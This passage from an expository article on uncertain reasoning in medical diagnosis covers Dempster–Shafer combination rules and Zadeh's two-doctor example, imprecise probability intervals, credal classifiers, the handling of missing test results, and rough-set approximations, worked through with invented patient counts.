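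Combining a mass function with itself by the cautious rule leaves it unchanged, and the order of the findings doesn't matter. If two reports share some evidence and each adds something of its own, the shared part counts once. However, the rule also doesn't increase support when independent findings agree. If two unrelated tests each support hepatitis to 0.5, the combined support is still 0.5, although it should be 0.75. It is therefore still necessary to know how the sources are related, but the rule makes not knowing less dangerous when many symptoms have one cause. Researchers are still developing the rule, for example in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026).

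### Zadeh's example

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is a medical example that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, gave in 1979. Two doctors examine the same patient. Dr A assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dr B assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

| | Dr B: concussion 0.99 | Dr B: tumour 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dr A: meningitis 0.99** | conflict 0.9801 | conflict 0.0099 |
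| **Dr A: tumour 0.01** | conflict 0.0099 | tumour 0.0001 |

The conflict is 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 is all assigned to the tumour, and dividing it by 0.0001 gives 1. By Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million. If both had given it 0, the rule would give no answer, because it would require dividing 0 by 0.

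The result does not depend on assuming that the sources are independent. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises the rule to sources that depend on each other in any specified way. But the two reports have only the tumour in common, so any version of the rule that leaves some mass after removing the conflict must assign all of it to the tumour.

Zadeh objected to the rescaling, and in the 1980s he and Ralescu proposed a condition that evidence must meet before it can be combined (*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*). They imagine a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source. The mass a source gives to an entry is the share of rows with that entry in the source's column. Two sources can be combined only if there is such a table in which the two entries in every row overlap. Dr A's "meningitis" overlaps with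 nothing in Dr B's report, so the two reports cannot be combined under this condition.

The condition would also forbid the last step of the jaundice calculation, since a table can't have hepatitis in 80% of its rows and "anything but hepatitis" in 70% without contradictions. That seems too strict, because the 0.8 and 0.7 describe how far to trust two findings about one patient, and findings that are each fairly trustworthy sometimes disagree. Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different table model, in which the masses are conditional and Zadeh's restriction does not affect the rule.

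### Are the doctors' numbers at fault?

Defenders of the rule first reply that probability theory gives the same answer. When all the mass is on single diagnoses, Dempster's rule multiplies the numbers for each diagnosis and rescales the results. Xu and colleagues prove that this is the same as Bayes' theorem if one mass function is the base rate and the others are likelihoods rescaled to add up to 1. If the doctors' numbers are read as likelihoods, Dr A's mean that the findings are impossible in a patient with concussion, and Dr B's mean that they are impossible in a patient with meningitis. A Bayesian would therefore also conclude that the patient has a tumour, unless the tumour's base rate is 0.

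High conflict isn't unusual in a Bayesian calculation. In the example of a disease with a base rate of 1% and a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 18, the rescaled likelihoods are 0.947 and 0.053, and the conflict between the base rate and the test is 0.94. Dempster's rule still gives the correct probability of disease, 15%.

This reply shows that belief functions are no worse than probabilities here, which would not satisfy someone who dislikes both answers. The second reply, that the doctors should not have assigned any zeros, better explains why the answer looks wrong. Daniel notes that Dr A's numbers make concussion completely implausible, and Dr B's do the same for meningitis. If both doctors are entitled to that certainty, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Hardly any doctor would be so certain, and a more natural reading is that each thought of two diseases and forgot the third.

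Suppose each doctor gives 0.98 to the preferred diagnosis, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.01 to the other doctor's diagnosis. The probability of a tumour then falls from 100% to 0.5%. If the last figure is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the preferred diagnosis at 0.9899, the probability of a tumour is 34%. So the zeros cause the strange result, but replacing them with small probabilities depends on numbers that nobody can estimate, because no physician can reliably distinguish one chance in 10,000 from none.

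Belief functions can avoid this by leaving some mass on Ω. Denœux argues that nearly all mass functions should do so, because evidence is rarely conclusive. Even for a coin toss, he would leave a little on Ω rather than assign exactly 0.5 each to heads and tails, in case the coin isn't perfectly balanced. If each doctor leaves 1% of the mass on Ω, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumour 0.015.

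### Discounting

The third reply is that the doctors are not fully reliable, and that the calculation should take this into account. Shafer's method of *discounting* multiplies every mass by the source's reliability and moves the remainder to Ω. With a discount of 10%, Dr A's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for Ω, and Dr B's change in the same way. The products that remain are:

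- for meningitis, 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891, and the same for concussion
- for a tumour, 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019
- for Ω, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

They add up to 0.19. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion have a belief of 0.47 each, the tumour has 0.01, and 0.05 stays on Ω, which is a sensible summary of the two doctors' disagreement.

Discounting changes the result little when doctors agree. If Dr B had also given meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01, the combined belief in meningitis would be 0.9999 without discounting and 0.988 with it. It is therefore reasonable to discount every source from the start. Discounting only after a strange result would be hard to defend, because an unreliable doctor is just as unreliable when a colleague happens to agree.

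The 10% can be hard to estimate. A laboratory test may have a known error rate, but few hospitals record how often each doctor's first impression is correct. Xu and colleagues argue that Shafer's discounting is not a valid probability calculation, because it assigns the unreliable share to Ω as if the source had reported ignorance. Their own rule keeps that share separate until other evidence redistributes it.

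### Is the rule itself at fault?

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, reject these defences and argue that the rule itself is at fault. They designed an electrical circuit with three lamps, one for each disease, and two branches, one for each doctor. They used masses of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.99 and 0.01. The first branch sends 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp. The second sends 32.5 through the concussion lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps each carry 45% of the total current and the tumour lamp carries 10%. Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature does not combine evidence by Dempster's rule.

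The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The circuit calculates an average because currents from two branches add up, as Dezert and colleagues observe. The three lamps can also shine at once, whereas the patient is assumed to have exactly one of the three diseases. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is right when one of two reports applies and nobody knows which, and that multiplying is right when both reports rest on independent evidence about the same case. The circuit doesn't show which of these situations applies to two doctors. Averaging would also be a poor general rule for diagnosis, because two independent tests that each give a disease a 90% probability would still give 90% when combined.

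In a second, more troubling example, Dr A puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on {meningitis, concussion}, while Dr B puts 0.6 on a tumour, 0.3 on {meningitis, concussion} and 0.1 on Ω. The conflict is 0.6, and after rescaling, the result is the same as Dr A's original opinion. It would be the same even if Dr B raised the tumour to 0.95. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, describe this as "dictatorial power".

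Xu and colleagues reply that Dr A ruled out a tumour completely, and that Dr B had no view on which of the other two diseases was more likely. If Dr A is fully reliable, Dr B has nothing to add. The reply is correct, and the problem is again the zero, here the one Dr A assigned to a tumour. Discounting Dr A's report alone by 10% raises the belief in a tumour to 0.13. Still, a program that silently drops a doctor's warning of a tumour is dangerous even if its arithmetic follows from its assumptions, because in practice those assumptions are often false or impossible to check.

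Dezert, Wang and Tchamova (2012), in *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, say that the rule suits only certain situations, which still need to be identified. Daniel, who defends the rule, specifies that it is correct when the sources are independent and reliable, and that its results become less trustworthy as either condition weakens, even without conflict. The two sides are closer than the tone of their dispute suggests, since neither would use the rule to combine the findings of two doctors of unknown reliability who flatly contradict each other.

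### Other places to put the conflict

Several researchers have proposed other ways to assign the conflicting mass. Smets leaves it on the empty set. Ronald Yager moves it to Ω. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each contradictory product to the union of the two sets, so the 0.9801 from "meningitis" and "concussion" goes to {meningitis, concussion}. The table applies these rules to Zadeh's original numbers. The figures for concussion are the same as those for meningitis.

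| Rule | Meningitis, belief to plausibility | Tumour, belief to plausibility | Mass left undivided or on the empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 to 0 | 1 to 1 | none |
| Dempster after 10% discounting | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.05 on Ω |
| Smets | 0 to 0 | 0.0001 to 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 to 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.9999 on Ω |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 to 0.99 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.98 on {meningitis, concussion}, 0.02 on the other two pairs |

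The 0.9999 that Smets leaves on the empty set is a warning that the findings conflict. Someone has to respond to it, because Smets's method for making decisions rescales the masses and makes the tumour certain again.

The mass on the empty set can also raise a false alarm when sources agree. If ten doctors all give meningitis 0.9 and a tumour 0.1, they agree perfectly, yet combining their reports puts 0.65 on the empty set. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* describes this as a general problem, because the mass on the empty set approaches 1 after many combinations, making it impossible to tell real disagreement from an accumulation of reports. Martin, in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, likewise argues that this mass isn't really a measure of conflict.

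Yager's rule is cautious, but it loses information. It gives a tumour a plausibility of 1 even though both doctors thought one unlikely. In the last step of the jaundice calculation, where the conflict was only 0.56, it widens the interval for hepatitis from 0.55–0.68 to 0.24–0.86.

Dubois and Prade's rule gives the most useful answer of the three. The patient probably has meningitis or concussion, though the reports don't show which, and a tumour remains unlikely. The rule assumes only that at least one doctor is right, whereas Dempster's assumes that both are.

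However, the order of combination matters for both Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's. Suppose Dr C gives the same opinion as Dr A. If a program combines A with B and then adds C, the belief in meningitis is 0.99 by Yager's rule and 0.98 by Dubois and Prade's. If it combines A with C and then adds B, the belief is 0 by both rules. A diagnosis shouldn't depend on which doctor reported last. Combining all the reports in one step avoids the problem, but the program then has to store every report and start again whenever a new one arrives.

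How often this matters depends on how much the sources disagree. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, used Yager's rule to combine three outputs of a network that classifies everyday photographs. The average conflict was only 0.022, and changing the order of combination altered none of the classifications. Yager's and Dempster's rules were about equally accurate, at 94.3%. On the photographs that people disagreed about most, the mass on Ω averaged 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's. Both rules ranked the photographs by ambiguity about equally well, but after Dempster's rescaling the mass on Ω was too small to serve as a warning by itself.

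## How do interval-valued probabilities work in diagnosis?

An interval for the probability of a disease, such as 1% to 5%, comes from a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions compatible with what is known. The *lower probability* of a disease is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. If the probability of disease is 1% to 5%, the probability of no disease is 95% to 99%.

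The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Reporting only the range of opinions on each question loses information. In Ellsberg's urn, where 60 of the 90 marbles are blue or yellow, the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so can the probability of yellow. Every committee member agrees that the two add up to 2/3, but the intervals alone don't show this.

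### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these intervals in terms of bets. If a ticket pays $100 when a patient turns out to have a disease, a Bayesian who puts the probability at 3% has one fair price for it, $3, and would buy it for less or sell it for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Bruno de Finetti based his justification of probability on such prices. In 1961 C.A.B. Smith questioned the assumption that someone unwilling to buy at a given price must be willing to sell at it, and in 1991 Walley built a full theory on that doubt.

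In Walley's theory, the lower probability sets the highest price at which a person would buy a bet, and the upper probability sets the lowest price at which they would sell it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the patient has the disease. Someone with an interval of 1% to 5% would buy the ticket for less than $1, sell it for more than $5, and do neither in between. De Cooman and Zaffalon argue in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that if that person had to either buy or sell at $3, the choice would be arbitrary. Someone with an interval of 0 to 1 would not trade at any price.

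The prices have to be consistent. For example, someone who would buy one ticket for $1 and another for $2 should be willing to buy both for $3. Buying prices meet Walley's consistency conditions exactly when they are the bets' lowest expected values across some set of probability distributions. The committee and betting interpretations are therefore mathematically equivalent. The betting comparison is less helpful at the bedside, where a physician can't always decline to act.

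### Updating an interval

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to every distribution in it. Take the earlier test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but suppose the base rate is between 1% and 5% instead of exactly 1%. A higher base rate always gives a higher probability of disease after the test, so only the two ends matter. After a positive result, the lower end gives 15%, as before, and the upper end gives

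$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.49$$

The table adds a negative result and a second positive result from an independent test of the same quality.

| | If the base rate is 1% | If the base rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 15% | 49% |
| After a negative result | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| After two positive results | 77% | 94% |

A positive result widens the interval from 4 percentage points to 33, and a second one narrows it to 18. However, the odds at the upper end stay about 5.2 times the odds at the lower end in every row, because each result multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio. Further tests bring the two probabilities together only by pushing both towards 0% or 100%. An interval of 0% to 100% stays the same whatever the result of an imperfect test, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to start without a base rate.

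The ends of the interval need as much justification as a single base rate would. If the lower end were 0.5% instead of 1%, the lower probability after a positive result would be 8% instead of 15%. A guessed range can therefore mislead too, although it at least makes the guess visible.

Sensitivity and specificity may also be uncertain, since researchers often measure them against a reference test that is sometimes wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds for this case and notes that a test may be more sensitive in patients with severe symptoms. If sensitivity in the example could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and specificity from 90% to 98%, the interval for the probability of disease after a positive result would widen to 7%–71%.

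### Antibody tests for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody knew what share of the population had caught the virus. Economist Charles Manski notes in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that studies of test accuracy regularly report sensitivity and specificity, but patients and clinicians want to know the probability of infection given a test result. He calculated bounds on this probability for antibody tests, which detect past infection, by treating sensitivity and specificity as known and letting the base rate vary over a range.

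*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), by Manski and Francesca Molinari, treats estimating the base rate as a missing-data problem. The overall infection rate is an average of the rates among tested and untested people, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a population has had a swab test and 30% of them have caught the virus. Since anywhere from none to all of the other 98% might have caught it, the overall rate is between 0.6% and 98.6%. If untested people are no more likely to have caught it than tested people, the upper bound falls to 30%. That assumption is plausible when most of the people tested have symptoms.

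Swab tests also miss some infections. Manski and Molinari found no firm basis for an exact figure, but suggested that experience with influenza tests might provide a credible range.

Suppose the antibody test has the same sensitivity and specificity as the test above, and the base rate is between 0.6% and 30%. The probability of past infection is then between 10% and 89% after a positive result, and between 0.06% and 4.3% after a negative one. So a negative result is quite informative even though the base rate is largely unknown, but a positive result doesn't settle whether the patient was infected.

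### Getting an interval from patient records

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* of 1996 turns counts into probability intervals. His example, which Bernard (2006) retells in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, is a bag of marbles in unknown colours. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants to know the probability that the next marble is red. A Bayesian who starts by giving every colour the same probability must first list the possible colours, and the answer depends on that list.

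Suppose n of N patients in the records had the disease. A common Bayesian method adds s imaginary patients, a proportion t of whom have the disease, which gives an estimate of

$$\frac{n + st}{N + s}$$

Walley keeps s fixed but allows every t between 0 and 1. The lower and upper probabilities are then

$$\frac{n}{N+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n+s}{N+s}$$

If 3 of 10 patients had the disease and s is 2, the interval is from 3/12 to 5/12, or 0.25 to 0.42. With no patients, it is from 0/2 to 2/2, or 0 to 1. In the marble example, the interval for red is 0.125 to 0.375, whatever other colours the bag contains. Likewise, the interval for hepatitis is the same whether the records list it as one disease or split it into viral and drug-induced forms.

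The interval's width is s/(N + s), so it depends on the number of patients but not on how many of them had the disease. The two physicians who both put a disease at 50% therefore have different intervals. With s = 2, the one who has seen 5,000 cases in 10,000 patients has an interval of 0.4999 to 0.5001, and the one with no records has 0 to 1. After each sees ten more patients, all with the disease, the first physician's interval is still close to 0.5, while the second's is 0.83 to 1. A physician with 10 cases among 20 patients would have an interval of 0.45 to 0.55.

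The range from 0.25 to 0.42 shows how much the estimate depends on the imaginary patients. It doesn't show how far the observed 3 in 10 might be from the true frequency by chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for the same data does account for chance, and it is much wider, at about 0.07 to 0.65. A clinician who took the narrower range as a bound on the true frequency would be overconfident.

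The choice of s is also an assumption that the data can't settle. Walley suggested 1 or 2. With s = 1, the interval for 3 cases in 10 shrinks to 0.27–0.36.

A less obvious weakness is that the model assumes error-free records. Some of the starting distributions it allows put almost all their probability on the disease never occurring. A single confirmed case rules this out, but if every recorded case might be an error, the records remain consistent with the disease never occurring. The lower probability then stays at 0 however many cases are recorded, and the upper probability stays at 1 for a similar reason. Since diagnoses in medical records are sometimes wrong, the model works only if its user ignores these errors or limits the starting distributions.

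### The naive credal classifier

A diagnosis usually rests on several findings. To combine them, *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) develops a classifier that uses Walley's intervals and assumes that findings are conditionally independent given the disease. Researchers have used the naive credal classifier to diagnose dementia, among other things.

Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients with jaundice, and a new patient has lost weight but has no pain. The classifier starts by counting, for each disease, all the patients and those with each finding. It then calculates a lowest and a highest score for the disease, in a form that Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues (2021) set out in *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier*. If n(c) patients had disease c, and n(x, c) of those also had finding x, then

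$$\text{lowest} = n(c) \prod_x \frac{n(x,c)}{n(c)+s}, \qquad \text{highest} = (n(c)+s) \prod_x \frac{n(x,c)+s}{n(c)+s}$$

Dividing every score by N + s would turn each one into a bound on the probability of having both the disease and the findings, but wouldn't affect the comparison. The table uses s = 1 and invented counts.

| | Gallstones | Hepatitis | Pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 40 | 10 |
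| With no pain | 10 | 30 | 7 |
| With weight loss | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 0.96 | 5.71 | 4.63 |
| Highest score | 1.29 | 6.80 | 6.55 |

For hepatitis, for example, the lowest score is 40 × 30/41 × 8/41 = 5.71.

One disease *dominates* another if its lowest score is at least as high as the other's highest score. Hepatitis and cancer both dominate gallstones, so the program drops gallstones. Hepatitis doesn't dominate cancer, because hepatitis's lowest score (5.71) is less than cancer's highest (6.55), and cancer doesn't dominate hepatitis. The output is the set {hepatitis, pancreatic cancer}. A *naive Bayes* classifier, which makes the same independence assumption but uses single probabilities, would give hepatitis 48%, cancer 44% and gallstones 8% from the raw frequencies, and would output hepatitis.

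Comparing separate intervals is slightly too cautious, because the imaginary patient can count in favour of both diseases at once. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, instead calculate the ratio of the two probabilities for each allowed starting distribution. In this example, hepatitis is between 0.92 and 1.22 times as probable as cancer. This range includes 1, so both diseases stay in the set.

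If the clinic had ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the lowest score for hepatitis would be 59.7 and the highest score for cancer would be 56.9. The program would then name hepatitis alone, although cancer would still have a probability of about 44%. A single diagnosis from this classifier means only that the starting assumptions don't affect which disease comes first. Other diseases can still be probable, and in this case it would be dangerous for a physician to stop looking for cancer.

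Flagging patients whose top diagnosis has a low probability under naive Bayes could miss some unreliable diagnoses. *Classification with Imprecise Probability* (de Campos, Antonucci and Corani, 2010) compares naive Bayes with a credal classifier on 4,500 photographs of materials such as textiles and wood. For 5% of the photographs, the most probable material depended on the starting assumptions. Naive Bayes was right about 56% of these, compared with 94% of the others, yet it gave its answer a probability above 90% for half of them, so a warning based on low probability would have missed that half. The credal classifier named an average of 2.4 of the 24 materials for these photographs, and its set included the right one 85% of the time.

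The classifier can also be indecisive for bad reasons. If none of the clinic's 40 hepatitis patients had lost weight, the lowest score for hepatitis would be 0, so hepatitis could not dominate any other disease, however well the remaining findings fitted. De Campos and colleagues describe a similar problem with diseases that never appear in the records. With s = 1, such a disease has a highest score of 1 regardless of the number of findings, while the scores of the recorded diseases shrink with each new finding. Three more findings, each present in half the patients for every recorded disease, would reduce the lowest score for hepatitis to 0.66. Because this is below 1, the classifier would include the unrecorded disease in its output, although nothing in the records supports it.

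This problem affected two medical data sets, one on hearing disorders and one on primary tumours, where the credal classifier often failed to decide even though naive Bayes could classify the patients reasonably well. De Campos and colleagues responded by excluding the most extreme starting distributions. Moral-García and colleagues changed how the classifier estimates the link between findings and diseases, and report that their version returns fewer possibilities without a significant loss of accuracy.

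### When a test result is missing

Most diagnostic programs ignore a missing test result. This is correct only if the result is *missing at random*, meaning here that a positive result is as likely to be missing as a negative one. If a laboratory phones in positive results immediately but takes days to file negative ones, a blank in the record is evidence of a negative result.

In an extreme example from De Cooman and Zaffalon, a disease has a base rate of 1% and a perfect test detects it. If a patient's result is missing, ignoring the test gives a 99% probability of no disease. But if only positive results go missing, the patient is certain to have the disease, and if only negative results go missing, the patient is certain not to. Without any information about why results go missing, the probability of no disease could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

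Their *conservative updating rule* calculates the probability of disease for every possible value of the missing result and keeps the full range. With the imperfect test used above and a base rate of 1%, a missing result gives an interval of 0.1% to 15%, whereas ignoring the test gives 1%. The interval allows for any link between what the result would be and whether it is missing, but it assumes that the disease does not otherwise affect whether it is missing. If some patients were too ill to take the test, for example, the interval could be too narrow.

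De Cooman and Zaffalon found a way to apply the rule to certain Bayesian networks in time proportional to the size of the input, even though ten missing yes-or-no results can be filled in 1,024 ways. They also show that learning more about why results are missing can shorten the list of possible diagnoses but never add one that the rule had excluded.

Corani and Zaffalon extended the naive credal classifier in the same way. Users can specify which findings are missing at random, and the program makes no assumption about the others. Corani and Zaffalon tested it on 18 data sets after deleting 5% of the values at random. The classifier gave a single answer in about 91% of cases when it treated the gaps as random, but in only 33% when it made no assumption about why the values were missing. Most of that extra caution was unnecessary, since the gaps were random. They acknowledge that the method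 can be too pessimistic.

They also built an example in which the caution was justified. Naive Bayes performed well in the usual tests on existing data but much worse on new cases of the same type. If the reason for missing results changes after the program goes into use, its accuracy on old records doesn't show how well it will perform on new ones. A hospital can avoid much of this trade-off by recording why each result is missing.

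### Belief functions as credal sets

Every belief function defines a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions that give each set of diagnoses a probability at least equal to its belief. Dividing each mass among the diagnoses in its set in every possible way produces the same distributions. The jaundice finding put 0.6 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis} and 0.4 on the whole frame, so its credal set contains every distribution in which hepatitis and cirrhosis together have a probability of at least 0.6.

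Walley's intervals can be expressed as Dempster–Shafer masses. For 3 cases in 10, the interval of 0.25 to 0.42 corresponds to masses of 0.25 on "disease", 0.58 on "no disease" and 0.17 on the whole frame. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) presents another belief-function model for counts, with results that don't depend on how the categories are listed.

Many credal sets, however, don't come from any belief function. One is the set in the example with a base rate of 1% to 5% and a fixed sensitivity and specificity. Calculating masses from its lower probabilities gives "disease or a positive result" a mass of −0.002, and a mass can't be negative. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, cite Judea Pearl's observation that belief functions often can't represent imprecise knowledge about conditional probabilities. This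 is a significant limitation in medicine, where sensitivity and specificity are conditional probabilities.

A belief function and a credal set that agree at first can disagree after new evidence, as they did on the jaundice finding after another test ruled out hepatitis. Gong and Meng analyse a starker case, the three prisoners puzzle, which can be restated as a diagnostic problem. Of 300 patients, 100 have disease A, 100 have B and 100 have C. For each patient, a laboratory reports either "not B" or "not C", and the report is always true. It must therefore report "not C" for patients with B and "not B" for patients with C. For patients with A it can report either, and nobody knows how it chooses.

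Suppose the report is "not B". All 100 patients with C get this report, as do some unknown number x of the patients with A. The probability of A is therefore x/(100 + x), which is between 0 and 1/2. Updating every distribution gives this interval.

Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for disease A after the report "not B". Before the report, "A, with either report", "B, with the report 'not C'" and "C, with the report 'not B'" each have a mass of 1/3. The report "not B" eliminates the mass for B. A and C each keep their full 1/3 because both are compatible with the report, and rescaling gives 1/2 each.

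Gong and Meng point out that this answer is correct only if every patient with A gets the report "not B". By the same reasoning, Dempster's rule gives 1/2 after the report "not C", which is correct only if every patient with A gets that report. The two conditions contradict each other, yet the probability of A rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever report the patient gets. Someone who priced bets this way would sell a $100 ticket on A for $34 before the report and buy it back for $49 afterwards, which guarantees a loss of $15. Updating every distribution never guarantees such a loss.

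Gong and Meng show that whether Dempster's rule is appropriate depends on how the information arose. They consider a fair coin toss and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, with unknown odds. A witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness just happened to see both events, the boxer's chance of having won could still be anything from 0 to 1. But if the coin decided the fight, the chance is 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives. The rule is therefore better suited to information about how a system works than to a report that was one of several that might have arrived, as most test results are.

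When both methods apply, the interval from updating every distribution always contains the one from Dempster's rule. In the laboratory example, the interval from Dempster's rule was narrower because of an assumption about the laboratory that no one had checked, so its precision was not a reason to prefer it.

### When any result widens the interval

In the laboratory example, the probability of A is exactly 1/3 before the report. Updating every distribution on the report gives an interval of 0 to 1/2, whether the report is "not B" or "not C". When a new observation widens the interval whatever its result, the effect is called *dilation*. The earlier example with a base rate of 1% to 5% isn't dilation, because a positive test widened the interval but a negative one narrowed it.

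Critics object that no one should be certain to know less after receiving information. Before the report, a physician would pay up to $33 for a ticket worth $100 if the patient has disease A, but afterwards would pay nothing, whichever report came back. It would then seem reasonable to pay the laboratory not to send the report, which is strange when the report is free. And if the physician knows in advance that the interval will be 0 to 1/2, it is hard to see why it isn't 0 to 1/2 already.

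An example from Gong and Meng makes dilation look more reasonable. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a clinical trial that randomly assigns treatment I to one of them and treatment II to the other. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. Then Oreta learns that Tang has treatment I. The probability now depends on whether treatment II is better than treatment I, which nobody knows, so it widens to the interval from 0 to 1. The same would happen if Tang had treatment II. Oreta hasn't lost any knowledge. The 1/2 was reliable only because the random assignment cancelled out the difference between the treatments, and learning the assignment makes that difference matter.

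The two intervals in the laboratory example also don't show how the probabilities of A after each report are linked. If the probability of A is 0 after "not B", it must be 1/2 after "not C", and vice versa. The credal set keeps this link, so it contains no distribution in which both reports lower the probability of A, although the separate intervals seem to allow one.

Gong and Meng argue that how troubling dilation is depends on what the interval means. If the interval estimates a true probability, a procedure that is certain to make the estimate vaguer is hard to defend. If it gives buying and selling prices for bets, a wider interval only means declining more bets, which can't produce a guaranteed loss. Neither interpretation fully suits a physician, who wants a good estimate and often can't decline to act.

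Dilation occurs here because the physician does not know how the laboratory chooses between the two reports for patients with A. The laboratory could end this uncertainty by explaining how it chooses. Until it does, the physician can rely on the figure of 1/3 for patients as a whole, but not for those who received a particular report.

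## What does rough classification do with patients it cannot tell apart?

If two patients have the same recorded findings but only one has the disease, rough classification puts them in a separate group, because no rule based on those findings can classify both correctly. The method starts from a table of past patients and requires no prior probabilities or independence assumptions. Computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced the underlying theory in *Rough sets* (1982).

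### Eight patients with jaundice

Suppose a clinic recorded three findings for eight patients with jaundice and later learned which of them had gallstones. Each row describes patients with identical findings.

| Pain | Fever | Weight loss | Patients | With gallstones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 3 |
| yes | no | no | 3 | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 0 |

Patients in the same row are *indiscernible*. Five of the eight have gallstones, but no combination of findings picks out exactly those five. Rough classification therefore encloses them between two sets that the findings can pick out. Let X be the set of patients with the disease and [x] the group of patients indiscernible from patient x. The *lower approximation* of X contains the patients whose whole group has the disease, and the *upper approximation* contains those with at least one diseased patient in their group:

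$$\underline{X} = \{x : [x] \subseteq X\}, \qquad \overline{X} = \{x : [x] \cap X \neq \emptyset\}$$

The lower approximation here is the three patients with fever, and the upper approximation is the six with pain. The difference between them, the *boundary region*, is the three patients with pain but no fever. Pawlak defines the *accuracy* of the approximation as the size of the lower divided by the size of the upper, which is 3/6 or 0.5. This differs from the share of correct diagnoses, since a physician who diagnosed gallstones in everyone with pain would be right about seven of the eight patients.

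Recording another finding can shrink the boundary. An ultrasound scan, for example, might separate the patient without gallstones from the other two. But recording more patients with the same three findings can't shrink it, because the group would still contain patients with different diagnoses. *Rough Sets*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, therefore describes the uncertainty as a property of the data.

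### Reducts and rules

A *reduct* is a set of attributes that keeps all the groups separate, but would not if any attribute were removed from it. The example has two reducts, {pain, fever} and {fever, weight loss}. The clinic could therefore stop recording either pain or weight loss, but not fever. If it stopped recording fever, the six patients with pain, five of whom have gallstones, would form one group. The lower approximation would then be empty and the accuracy would be 0. Many later studies use a looser definition, which lets groups merge as long as the approximations stay the same.

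The approximations also provide diagnostic rules. "Fever means gallstones" and "no pain means no gallstones" are *certain* rules, because they have no exceptions in the table. The boundary gives only the *possible* rule that a patient with pain but no fever may have gallstones.

Pawlak, in *Combining Rough Sets and Bayes' Rule*, attaches two numbers to each rule. Its *certainty* is the share of patients fitting the rule who have the disease, and its *coverage* is the share of patients with the disease who fit the rule. For the possible rule, the certainty is 2/3 and the coverage is 2/5. Bayes' theorem connects them:

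$$\text{certainty} = \frac{\text{coverage} \times \text{share with gallstones}}{\text{share fitting the rule}} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.625}{0.375} \approx 0.67$$

Pawlak correctly points out that this relationship holds within the data, without reference to prior probabilities, but the share of patients with gallstones in the table serves as a base rate. If a physician used the rule in a population where 1% of people have gallstones, the certainty would fall from 67% to 1.2%, assuming the findings were as common among people with gallstones, and among people without them, as they are in the table.

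Shusaku Tsumoto, a Japanese researcher in medical informatics, used the approximations to imitate how physicians narrow down a diagnosis. Tsumoto notes in *Discovery of Knowledge about Drug Side Effects in Clinical Databases* that a physician may have to consider more than 60 diseases for a patient with a headache. The physician first excludes diseases whose necessary symptoms are absent, then looks for symptoms specific to one of the remaining diseases. An exclusion rule needs a coverage of 1, meaning that every patient with the disease had the symptom. In the jaundice example, every patient with gallstones had pain, so the physician can rule out gallstones in a patient without pain. A rule for suspecting a disease needs a certainty of 1, as fever has in the example.

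### The link to belief functions

Suppose someone picks one of the eight patients at random without revealing any findings. The mass function that corresponds to rough classification puts 3/8 on "gallstones" for the patients with fever, 2/8 on "no gallstones" for those without pain, and 3/8 on the whole frame for those in the boundary. The belief in gallstones is 3/8 and the plausibility is 6/8. These are the sizes of the lower and upper approximations divided by the number of patients.

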